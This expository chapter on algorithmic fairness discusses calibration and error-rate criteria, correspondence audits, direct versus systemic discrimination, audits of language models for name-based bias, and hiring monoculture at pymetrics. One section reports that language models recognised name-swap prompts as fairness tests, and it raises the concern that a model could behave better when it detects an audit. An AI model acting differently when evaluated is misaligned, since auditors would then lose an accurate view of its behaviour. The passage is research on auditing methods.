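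David Gray Grant goes further in *Equalized odds is a requirement of algorithmic fairness* (2023). His argument rests on the "evidentiary unfairness" described in the first section. Like the students with good papers in Filbert's section, reliable members of a disadvantaged group are misjudged more often because the available evidence makes them look weak, and unequal error rates measure this burden. But the defence does not cover every use of a score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant is among those who note that extra false positives seem unfair when they lead to prison but not when they lead to helpful services.

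Fabian Beigang proposes keeping both kinds of criteria but comparing only matched pairs, people from different groups who are alike in every other relevant respect. If the matched groups have equal base rates, the theorem no longer prevents a score from having both equal error rates and equal predictive value.

The result then depends on which respects count as relevant. At the bank in the first section, matching applicants by income would eliminate the whole disparity, because applicants with equal incomes repaid at equal rates in both groups. But anyone who thinks the incomes reflect past exclusion would say the matching had hidden the problem. The same difficulty arises if, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, such traits are part of what race and sex are.

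### Problems for calibration

Calibration passed Hedden's test, but it is a weak guarantee of fairness. A court could give every Black defendant in Broward County a score of 51% and every white defendant a score of 39%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated by race, even though they depend only on race. The philosopher Benjamin Eva describes a lender that scores applicants only by postcode, to avoid lending to Black people. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are still calibrated.

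Calibration also depends on the recorded outcome, which for COMPAS is arrest, not crime. Suppose police arrest 80% of Black reoffenders and 60% of white reoffenders, and never arrest anyone who hasn't reoffended. A score with a 48% chance of arrest in both groups would then mean a 60% chance of reoffending for Black defendants and 80% for white defendants. Long thinks this kind of miscalibration is plausible for COMPAS and a better reason for concern than the false positive rates.

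In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the claim, often made by supporters of calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Her objection is that each person belongs to many groups. For a Black woman in the table of borrowers, a score of two thirds means a 67% chance of repayment if the lender thinks of her as a woman or as a Black person, but a 100% chance if the lender thinks of her as a Black woman. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race does not solve it, because nothing shows that race is the right way to group this borrower. Hu argues that every attempt to draw conclusions about individuals from group statistics has the same problem, so her objection does not favour equal error rates over calibration.

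### Criteria as evidence

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that even calibration is not necessary for fairness. Suppose a city gives every house the maximum score for lead paint, because removing the paint is cheap and missing a case could poison a child. If Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, the same score corresponds to a different rate of lead paint in each group, so the scores are not calibrated. Yet nobody has grounds for complaint, because the city treats every house.

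Since each criterion has counterexamples of this kind, Fleisher proposes treating a violation of any of the criteria as evidence that an algorithm, or the social system around it, is unfair. Other facts can strengthen or cancel that evidence. The gap in COMPAS's false positive rates, for example, is a reason to examine how police make arrests. On this view the impossibility theorems are not a moral dilemma, because it is normal for evidence to conflict.

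The proposal suits a careful auditor, but it is less useful to someone who has to approve or reject a system. People can use evidence of unfairness only if they have some idea of what unfairness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that scholars in this field often talk past one another because they have not said what they think fairness requires.

### What the criteria leave out

Some critics think the whole debate has the wrong focus. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, drawing on Iris Marion Young, argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) that fairness criteria focus on how a system distributes benefits and burdens, and so neglect the institutions and social norms that produce the inequality. Arvind Narayanan makes a related complaint in his 2022 lecture *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination*. He argues that researchers usually work with data from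 a single moment, which hides how disadvantages accumulate, and that they tend to treat existing conditions as a neutral starting point.

The bank in the first section illustrates this criticism. Its scores are calibrated and its error rates are unequal, and neither depends on whether the income gap came from past exclusion or had an innocent cause.

Hedden replies that an unjust result need not come from an unfair algorithm. The injustice may lie in society or in how people use the predictions, and the best remedy may be reparations, criminal justice reform or a different threshold. He compares this to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A government could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners, rather than abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions.

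This is a good answer to anyone who expects a formula to detect every injustice, but it is less reassuring when the people who run the system cannot carry out the other half of the plan. A bank can change its threshold but not its applicants' past incomes, and poorer drivers still pay the charge if the tax cut never comes.

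## What can an audit of individual decisions detect, and what does it miss?

Fairness criteria compare whole groups, so a gap between groups may come from how a decision-maker treats people or from differences in their applications. In a correspondence audit, researchers isolate the treatment by sending out applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and comparing the responses.

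The method grew out of activism. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to measure discrimination that was still legal. In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large audits in which people posed as tenants and buyers. Researchers can never match two human testers exactly, which is one reason audits on paper later became more common.

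### What swapping a name proves

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known correspondence audit in 2001 and 2002. They answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and sent four fictitious résumés to each employer. Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

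The researchers controlled what each résumé contained, so differences in qualifications cannot explain this gap. The audit doesn't show why employers treated the names differently, because dislike and statistical discrimination would both produce a gap. A name may also suggest social class, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can vary race alone, as an earlier section explained.

An audit also reveals little about any single decision. An employer who calls Emily but not Lakisha may have chosen between them at random. If employers called back 25% of white applicants and 22.9% of Black applicants, researchers would need about 6,500 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021) reports a gap of 2.1 percentage points, based on more than 83,000 applications sent to 108 companies.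 The standard deviation between companies was 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation above the average had a gap of 4.0 points and one the same distance below it had almost none. Despite the word "systemic" in the title, this is direct discrimination in the sense used here, because employers were responding to the names themselves.

Callback gaps also vary with the kind of job. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new college graduates. In management jobs, callbacks were 28% to 43% lower for several groups, including Black men, Black women and white women. Braun and colleagues explain the variation between jobs with a model in which discrimination rises with discretion, the share of hiring decisions that rests on subjective judgment instead of verifiable facts.

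### A gap of zero

Suppose a program has no discretion and only adds up verifiable facts, awarding 10 points for each year of work experience. Two groups of applicants are equally able, but earlier employers rejected group B more often, so its members have three years of experience and members of group A have four. If an auditor submits the same résumé, with four years of experience, under a name from each group, it scores 40 points both times. But the real applicants score 40 and 30. The audit missed this 10-point difference because the auditor gave both applicants the same experience.

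Statistical controls can hide a difference in the same way. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* describes research by Federal Reserve economists on mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. After controlling for factors such as credit scores, they found much less racial discrimination by lenders than a study of 1990 applications had. Critics object that discrimination elsewhere helped shape those scores.

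### Dividing the total

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, propose a way to measure both parts. Total discrimination is the difference in average treatment between equally qualified members of two groups:

total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

A correspondence audit measures the direct part. The systemic part is the remainder, which affects the decision through other characteristics, such as experience. In the example above, the direct part is 0 and the systemic part is 10.

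The division is less clear when a decision-maker also values the same experience differently depending on the applicant's group. Suppose a manager awards 10 points per year of experience to applicants from group A but 8 to applicants from group B.

| Invented figures | Name from group A | Name from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of experience | 40 | 32 |
| Three years of experience | 30 | 24 |

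The typical applicant from A scores 40 and the typical applicant from B scores 24, a total gap of 16. If the name is changed first, the score falls from 40 to 32, and removing a year then lowers it to 24, so the direct and systemic parts are 8 each. If the year is removed first, the score falls from 40 to 30, and changing the name then lowers it to 24, so the direct part is 6 and the systemic part is 10. Bohren and colleagues accept both calculations and also offer their average, which here is 7 for the direct part and 9 for the systemic part.

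The missing year can matter in two ways. It may conceal ability that the applicant already has. An employer who knew about the earlier rejections could then add 10 points to correct the score. Or the applicant may have missed a chance to learn useful skills, so the rejections made them less productive. Adding 10 points would then overstate the applicant's present productivity, although the disadvantage still came from discrimination.

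### The iterated audit

To measure the systemic part of discrimination, researchers need applications that reflect the effects of earlier discrimination. In a working paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) based theirs on an experiment in which the sociologist Devah Pager sent matched pairs of people to apply for entry-level jobs. In that experiment, 34% of the white applicants but only 14% of the equally qualified Black applicants got past the first stage. The economists used these rates to decide how many of their fictitious white and Black applicants had held an entry-level job.

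| Résumé set | Names | Résumés listing an entry-level job |
|---|---|---|
| A | White | 2 of 6 |
| B | Black | 2 of 6 |
| C | Black | 1 of 6 |

The 208 participants were hiring managers looking for staff. Each rated four résumés from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to hire the applicant. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used the ratings to match them with real candidates.

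Set C scored 0.46 points lower than set A, or 19% of a standard deviation. The direct part, the difference between sets A and B, was 0.08 points and statistically insignificant. The systemic part, the difference between sets B and C, was 0.39 points. The managers produced the total gap even though the researchers had told them about Pager's results and the unequal chances of gaining experience.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the total gap was real than of how much of it was direct and how much systemic. The systemic part was significant only at the 10% level, and the margin of error on the direct part was about 0.4 points either way, so direct discrimination could have accounted for the whole gap. Telling the managers about past discrimination may also have made them more careful with Black applicants.

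### The experiments in the journal version

The 2025 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* illustrates the method with two other experiments. An October 2024 draft (Bohren, Hull and Imas 2024) gives their details. In the first, the researchers applied for jobs at car companies, which had shown especially large racial gaps in Kline and colleagues' audit.

| Callback rate | White names | Black names |
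|---|---|---|
| No work experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

An audit of experienced applicants would report a gap of 4 points. It would miss the larger gap at the start of a career, which makes experience harder for Black applicants to get. How much this matters depends on how many jobs are available. In a separate survey, hiring managers in the industry said that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. Treating applications as independent, the chance of getting at least one offer is then:

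| Jobs applied for | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

The share of people who gain experience rises from almost none when there are very few openings to almost all when there are very many. In the researchers' fuller calculation, which uses the median of eight local openings, total discrimination in the second round of hiring is nearly double the direct part.

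In the second experiment, the researchers gave a language model identical résumés under men's and women's names and had it write letters of recommendation. The model wrote that Matthew "independently spearheaded projects" and that Emily "reliably developed and maintained software applications". Then 296 hiring managers in science and technology rated candidates from three sets: men with letters written for men, women with the same letters but with names and pronouns changed, and women with letters written for women.

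Managers rated women with women's letters 0.29 standard deviations lower than men on likelihood of hiring, and would have paid the men 21% more. When women had the men's letters, neither gap was significant. An audit that changed only the name would have found no significant bias in the managers' decisions. Counting words about ability or leadership would also have missed the problem, because such measures explained almost none of the gap. Software wrote the letters, so the size of the effect may differ for letters that people write.

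### Who counts as equally qualified?

Every figure for total discrimination depends on which people the researcher treats as equals. The bank in the first section lent only to people with high incomes, and the approval gap between its two groups takes three different values depending on this choice.

| Applicants treated as equally qualified | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap in percentage points |
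|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the same income | Same as B | Same as A | 0 |
| Those who would repay | 84% | 46% | 38 |
| Everyone | 80% | 40% | 40 |

The 2024 draft adds that a gap counts as systemic discrimination only if it results from direct discrimination in other decisions that the researcher has chosen to include. The 38-point gap would count if discrimination by employers had lowered group B's incomes, but not if incomes differed for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

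The draft illustrates the choice with three imaginary economists who study racial discrimination in doctors' recommendations for cancer screening. The first gives doctors identical notes about Black and white patients and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second has patients report identical histories to a nurse, who writes the notes, and finds slight discrimination against Black patients because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large disparity against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family's medical history.

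All three results can be right because they start from different points in the process. The first would help someone who trains doctors, while the second points to the nurse's notes and the third to missing family histories. Courts must also choose a starting point, as in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court case on diploma requirements that a later section covers. No statistical method can determine which one to choose. Treating everyone as equally qualified counts every difference between groups as discrimination, while matching people on everything in their files captures only direct discrimination.

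### A thin slice of the process

A correspondence audit can miss even direct discrimination if it occurs at a stage the audit doesn't cover. Vecchione and colleagues say such audits provide a "thin slice" view. They cite a review of more than 100 audits of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Auditors have ethical reasons to stop early, since an employer loses little time reading a fake résumé, but a fake candidate at an interview may take a real candidate's place.

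People often find work through friends and relatives. An audit misses this hiring when the vacancy is never advertised, because researchers have nowhere to send a fictitious résumé. If people mostly know others of their own race or class, this kind of hiring can exclude outsiders without anyone rejecting them.

An audit of software can miss how people configure it and how they act on its results. The American Civil Liberties Union showed that Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon objected that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80% instead of the recommended 99%, and the group replied that 80% was the default setting. Judges also follow risk scores inconsistently, so a fair score can still lead to unfair sentences. Vecchione and colleagues therefore want auditors to test systems as people use them.

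### Swapping names for language models

Language models are much easier to audit than employers because a researcher can send one model the same application under dozens of names, which no employer would tolerate. Yet some of these audits have found that models favour women and minorities, and others have found the opposite.

One possible explanation was the format of the question. In an earlier test on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of those applicants when ranking requests side by side. Bai and colleagues' association tests had also suggested that side-by-side comparison brings out more bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal seen in the aid test also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine.

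The study used 12 applicant profiles in each field, each submitted under 40 names, with five names for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. There were 40,726 requests in total.

None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The correction is needed because 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average even if names had no effect. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.05 points higher than white names, a difference that would have been barely significant without the correction. The models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with a margin of error of about 0.4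 points.

With that margin, the test would easily have detected a gap like the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, although the applications were different. The ranking test's sensitivity varied by field. In hiring, the data rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than 0.05 places in a list of four, which is smaller than the 0.07-place penalty that the charity study found for Asian names. In lending and medicine, the test could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.13 and 0.23 places, respectively, so it could have missed one as large as the charity study's.

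### When the model knows it is a test

A model that recognises an audit might behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the request had contained one résumé under four names, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When they answered in their own words, they described it as such a test 89% of the time.

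In another version, the researchers hid the comparison by giving the four applicants different qualifications and balancing these across many requests, so that each race appeared equally often at every level of qualification. Only 2% of the models' own descriptions then mentioned fairness or bias. The multiple-choice question still produced that answer 70% of the time, but it also did so 74% of the time for requests with no racial contrast, so the list of options was prompting it.

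The models gave equal ranks every time the four résumés were identical apart from the names. They did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which suggests they weren't simply evading a comparison of names. Equal ranks are a reasonable response to equal qualifications, so this obvious version of the test cannot reveal a preference. The ranking results above therefore all come from the hidden version.

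The order of the list mattered about as much as any demographic signal. The first applicant listed gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, but the data are too imprecise to show which effect is larger. An employer can shuffle the list to keep its order from favouring any group. An auditor who always put white names first could mistake the advantage of being listed first for racial bias.

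An audit can show the effect of names only if everything else is equal, and Vohra and Ravikiran nearly got this wrong. When they reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. They then found that their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

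### Pain treatment and random variation

In American medicine, Black and Hispanic patients receive less treatment for pain than white patients do. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether language models repeat this pattern. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, and presented each patient as a man or woman of one of four races. Some prompts stated race and sex, while others gave a name. In the larger of their two studies, they tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering.

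None of that study's 1,386 comparisons with white men was significant after correction. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, every difference was reliably smaller than one point, and on the clinician's cases all but one of 238 were smaller than a quarter of a point. Results for opioids were less certain, because the smaller study, of four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended strong opioids. Differences that large would matter greatly to patients.

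To interpret such comparisons, an auditor needs to know how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. If a model reverses 9% of its decisions when it receives the same prompt again, and also 9% when the auditor swaps the name, the swap has had no visible effect of its own. An audit that reported only the second figure would make random variation look like bias. As with the restyled complaints in an earlier section, the auditor should also check whether the changes favour one group or cancel out.

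The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. In the clinician's cases, one configuration gave the white male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%. Differences in how the models were run may explain part of this range. Still, a hospital that changed its software could alter everyone's treatment without creating a gap between groups.

### What a null result leaves untested

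Null results like these limit how large an effect a particular signal can have on a particular model in a particular prompt. They are good evidence against the idea that every current model rates people lower for having a Black-sounding name. But names are a weak signal, and Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect strongly affected the output of models that described Black people favorably when prompts mentioned them explicitly. Vohra and Ravikiran also used short prompts and mostly turned the models' reasoning off. When they turned it on for two models, the small advantage for Black names in hiring almost disappeared, though this was an exploratory test in one field.

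Because these audits gave every group the same qualifications, they could not have found systemic discrimination, however many requests they used. A language model's scores could be unaffected by names and still include 10 points for each year of experience. To measure the effect of that rule, an auditor would need applications like those in the iterated audit, where the groups' experience differs as it does among real applicants of equal ability.

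### Audits that expire

An audit may also become outdated when a model is withdrawn or its behaviour changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in start-ups, and how much, varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. The study ran in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. By the second round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias.

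Companies that buy access to a model have little control over when it changes. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they can edit at any time, and that they gave less notice than promised in both cases that could be checked. Yet New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini recommends repeating audits whenever the model changes and labelling every response with the model version that produced it. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged.

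Only one model was still available under its old name, so the study cannot show how often providers alter a model without renaming it. In every round, all the models invested more in founders from elite universities, and the model that was still available showed about four fifths of its original preference. The first audit therefore remained useful as a guide to the direction of this bias, but not to its size.

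## What appears when outcomes are followed across many employers?

A correspondence audit shows how employers respond to invented applicants, but not whether real people who apply to several employers meet the same obstacle each time. That could happen under algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from December 2018 to December 2022 that the software vendor pymetrics gave them. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

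### A score for resembling current employees

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers in that role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

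On average, a position attracted 2,404 applications, and the model recommended 58.2% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count the other applicants as rejected, because employers with so many applications were unlikely to consider them further. The researchers did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

The models therefore measured how closely applicants resembled people the employer had already hired, not how well they would do the job. As at St George's, this approach can repeat earlier choices. The models did not use race as an input, although how people play may act as a proxy for it. The company also tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that it had constrained them to avoid adverse impact during training. A model that meets this constraint in training may still violate it among actual applicants,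 but Bommasani and colleagues could not establish what caused the disparities they found.

### Applying the four-fifths rule

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant, which they test with this formula:

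z = difference between the two selection rates ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a z of at least 1.96, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

| Invented figures | Small position | Large position |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants recommended | 60 of 100 | 600 of 1,000 |
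| Black applicants recommended | 8 of 20 | 80 of 200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| z | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Adverse impact | No | Yes |

The test compares everyone who applied, whatever their qualifications. A low ratio may therefore reflect direct discrimination, systemic discrimination or differences unrelated to discrimination. It can prompt an investigation but does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

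Applied to all the pymetrics recommendations at once, the rule flags no racial group. Applied to each position separately, it gives a different result.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio from pooled rates (calculated) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with enough data | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
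| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.53% | 30.70% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that had enough data on Black applicants, and it is corrected for multiple testing. Without the correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) show adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much to a regulator choosing which employers to investigate.

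Some accounts of the study confuse applications with applicants. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) refers to "over 25% of Black applicants", although the article gives the correct figures. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, contains the same error.

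If the models had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. That is 29% of the 39,986 applications Black people sent to those positions, and 7.45% of all their applications. The equivalent shortfall for Asian applicants is 29,320 applications.

Stanford HAI also states that such tools "increase racial bias". The study can't show an increase, because it has no record of how the same employers would have chosen without the software.

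### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose an employer has two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each one.

| Invented figures | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Job 1 adversely affects group B and job 2 adversely affects group A, and both gaps are statistically significant. But when the two jobs are pooled, the groups' rates are identical. If job 1 is in finance and job 2 is in a warehouse, the equal pooled rates would do little to help people in group B who wanted to work in finance.

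Such complete reversals were probably uncommon at pymetrics, since only four positions adversely affected white applicants. Pooling can also hide a disparity by diluting it. If algorithms recommend 50% of each group for nine jobs, but 60% of group A and 30% of group B for a tenth, the impact ratio is 0.5 for the tenth job but 0.94 overall, assuming equal numbers of applications.

Pooling positions by occupation also hides most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although one in six positions showed adverse impact on them. Only architecture and engineering fell below the threshold overall, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

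US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues consider a pooled analysis improper or at least incomplete. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had pooled its results and found no cause for scrutiny, and guidance for New York City's audit law appears to allow pooling. Pooled figures can still help detect a modest gap that recurs across many small positions but may not be statistically significant in any one of them. An auditor who reports both pooled and job-by-job results can catch this kind of gap as well as gaps confined to particular jobs.

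Combining race and sex raises the figures further. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions that adversely affected Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.43%. Part of this rise comes from the method, because each group is now compared with the most selected of eight groups instead of four, and the highest of eight rates tends to be higher than the highest of four.

### What the missing data could change

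About 62% of the applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups, and the study excludes positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect they undercounted adverse impact. This is reasonable for the number of affected positions and people, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because the excluded positions may be better or worse than the included ones.

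The applicant pool was also international. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, while 54% gave no country, and London was the most common city. The study therefore applies an American standard to many people American law does not cover. Its data come from one vendor's games and end in 2022, so the results may not hold for software that reads résumés or for the language models that employers use now.

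### Rejected everywhere

Systemic rejection occurs when a person is rejected by every decision-maker they applied to. Some of it would happen by chance even if employers had nothing in common, so researchers need a baseline. Bommasani and colleagues calculate one by assuming that decisions are independent and multiplying the rejection rates of the positions a person applied to. For example, if 100 people apply to two employers that each recommend half of them, the baseline is 25 people rejected by both.

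| Invented figures | No recommendations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 25 people | 50 people | 25 people |
| Both employers use the same model | 50 people | 0 people | 50 people |

The employers make 100 recommendations in both cases, but sharing a model doubles the number of people who receive none. To measure this effect, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected from independent decisions. Here the ratio is 50 ÷ 25 = 2.

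Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions had been independent, only 3% would have received none. The study used a more precise baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rates were significantly higher than that baseline too.

Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, received no recommendation. The evidence for a general pattern is much stronger, because more than 530,000 people applied at least twice and systemic rejection exceeded the baseline at every number of applications studied. The study followed only applications to positions that pymetrics screened, and could not track any that the same people may have sent to other employers.

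There were 42 models that two employers shared, but few people applied to both employers. The games were a more common source of similarity. Twelve games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for up to 330 days. Someone who played badly once could therefore have those results used in every application for most of a year.

Sharing a general-purpose model may matter less than sharing training data. In experiments on standard datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* found that training models on the same data reliably made their failures coincide, while building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects.

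### Would applying more widely help?

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, so the researchers could find out how people would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their gameplay through its other models. This produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person earned recommendations from at least 52 models.

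Real people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also ran a narrower simulation. They linked two models if at least one person had applied through both, and limited each applicant to models linked to those they had applied through. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which the researchers drew at random. It took 25 applications for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter may consider, so getting an interview could take more applications.

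### Is the shared vendor to blame?

A systemic rejection rate above the baseline doesn't prove that monoculture is the cause, because some applicants may be weaker than others. Suppose two employers decide independently, and each rejects 10% of strong applicants and 70% of weak ones. If half of the applicants are weak, each employer rejects 40% overall, so the baseline for two rejections is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But both employers would reject 1% of strong applicants and 49% of weak ones, which is 25% of all applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding.

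For comparison, they reanalysed Kline and colleagues' audit of 108 companies. They treated résumés that shared a name and the other tested characteristics as one applicant, even if the addresses differed.

| Applications per fictitious applicant | Applicants | No callbacks, if decisions were independent | No callbacks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
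| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Overall, the observed rates did not differ significantly from the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Their fictitious applicants therefore had little of the variation in quality that would make the same person fail repeatedly. Real applicants vary a great deal, so some would probably have failed more often than the baseline predicts even if they had applied to the same 108 companies. Pymetrics probably added to systemic rejection by reusing game results, but the data do not show by how much.

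Kline and colleagues' audit also found that the fifth of companies with the most racial discrimination accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and it identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. An applicant rejected by one of these companies could often expect better treatment elsewhere, but that would no longer be true if most companies bought the same biased model.

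### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Monoculture may also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study companies that hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. Each company can rank candidates with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm that its competitors can also use.

Suppose two companies have one vacancy each, and one of the many candidates is a star. Each company's recruiter has a 60% chance of identifying the star, independently of the other, and the algorithm has an 80% chance. A recruiter or algorithm that fails to identify the star ranks that person too low to be hired.

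| One company's chance of hiring the star | Competitor uses its recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses its own recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| It uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

A company gains by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. Yet when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the star, compared with 42% when both rely on recruiters. Two recruiters assess the star separately, so one of the companies hires the star 60% + 40% × 60% = 84% of the time. When the algorithm misses the star, both companies do, so one of them hires the star only 80% of the time.

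Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, some shared algorithm will have this effect no matter how accurate the recruiters are. The loss can be small. The quality of hires fell by about 4% in one of their examples, and from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1 in another, which had three companies. A shared algorithm does better than separate recruiters if it is accurate enough, as it would be here if it recognised the star 90% of the time. With some kinds of ranking error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps.

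The result also assumes that recruiters make independent mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that human recruiters share many biases, such as overrating attractive people and underrating those with foreign accents. They also point out that a single algorithm could combine many separate assessments. In their simulations, companies made better hires when they shared a ranking based on the average of all their assessments than when they worked separately. But each company would still have to make its own assessment, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

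### Does monoculture exclude more people?

The philosophers Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, and Deborah Hellman argue that an employer that uses an arbitrary criterion does not usually wrong the people it rejects. They see a moral problem in monoculture, when one algorithm applies that criterion across a whole sector and shuts the same people out of many important opportunities. They think this matters even if those people do not belong to a disadvantaged group.

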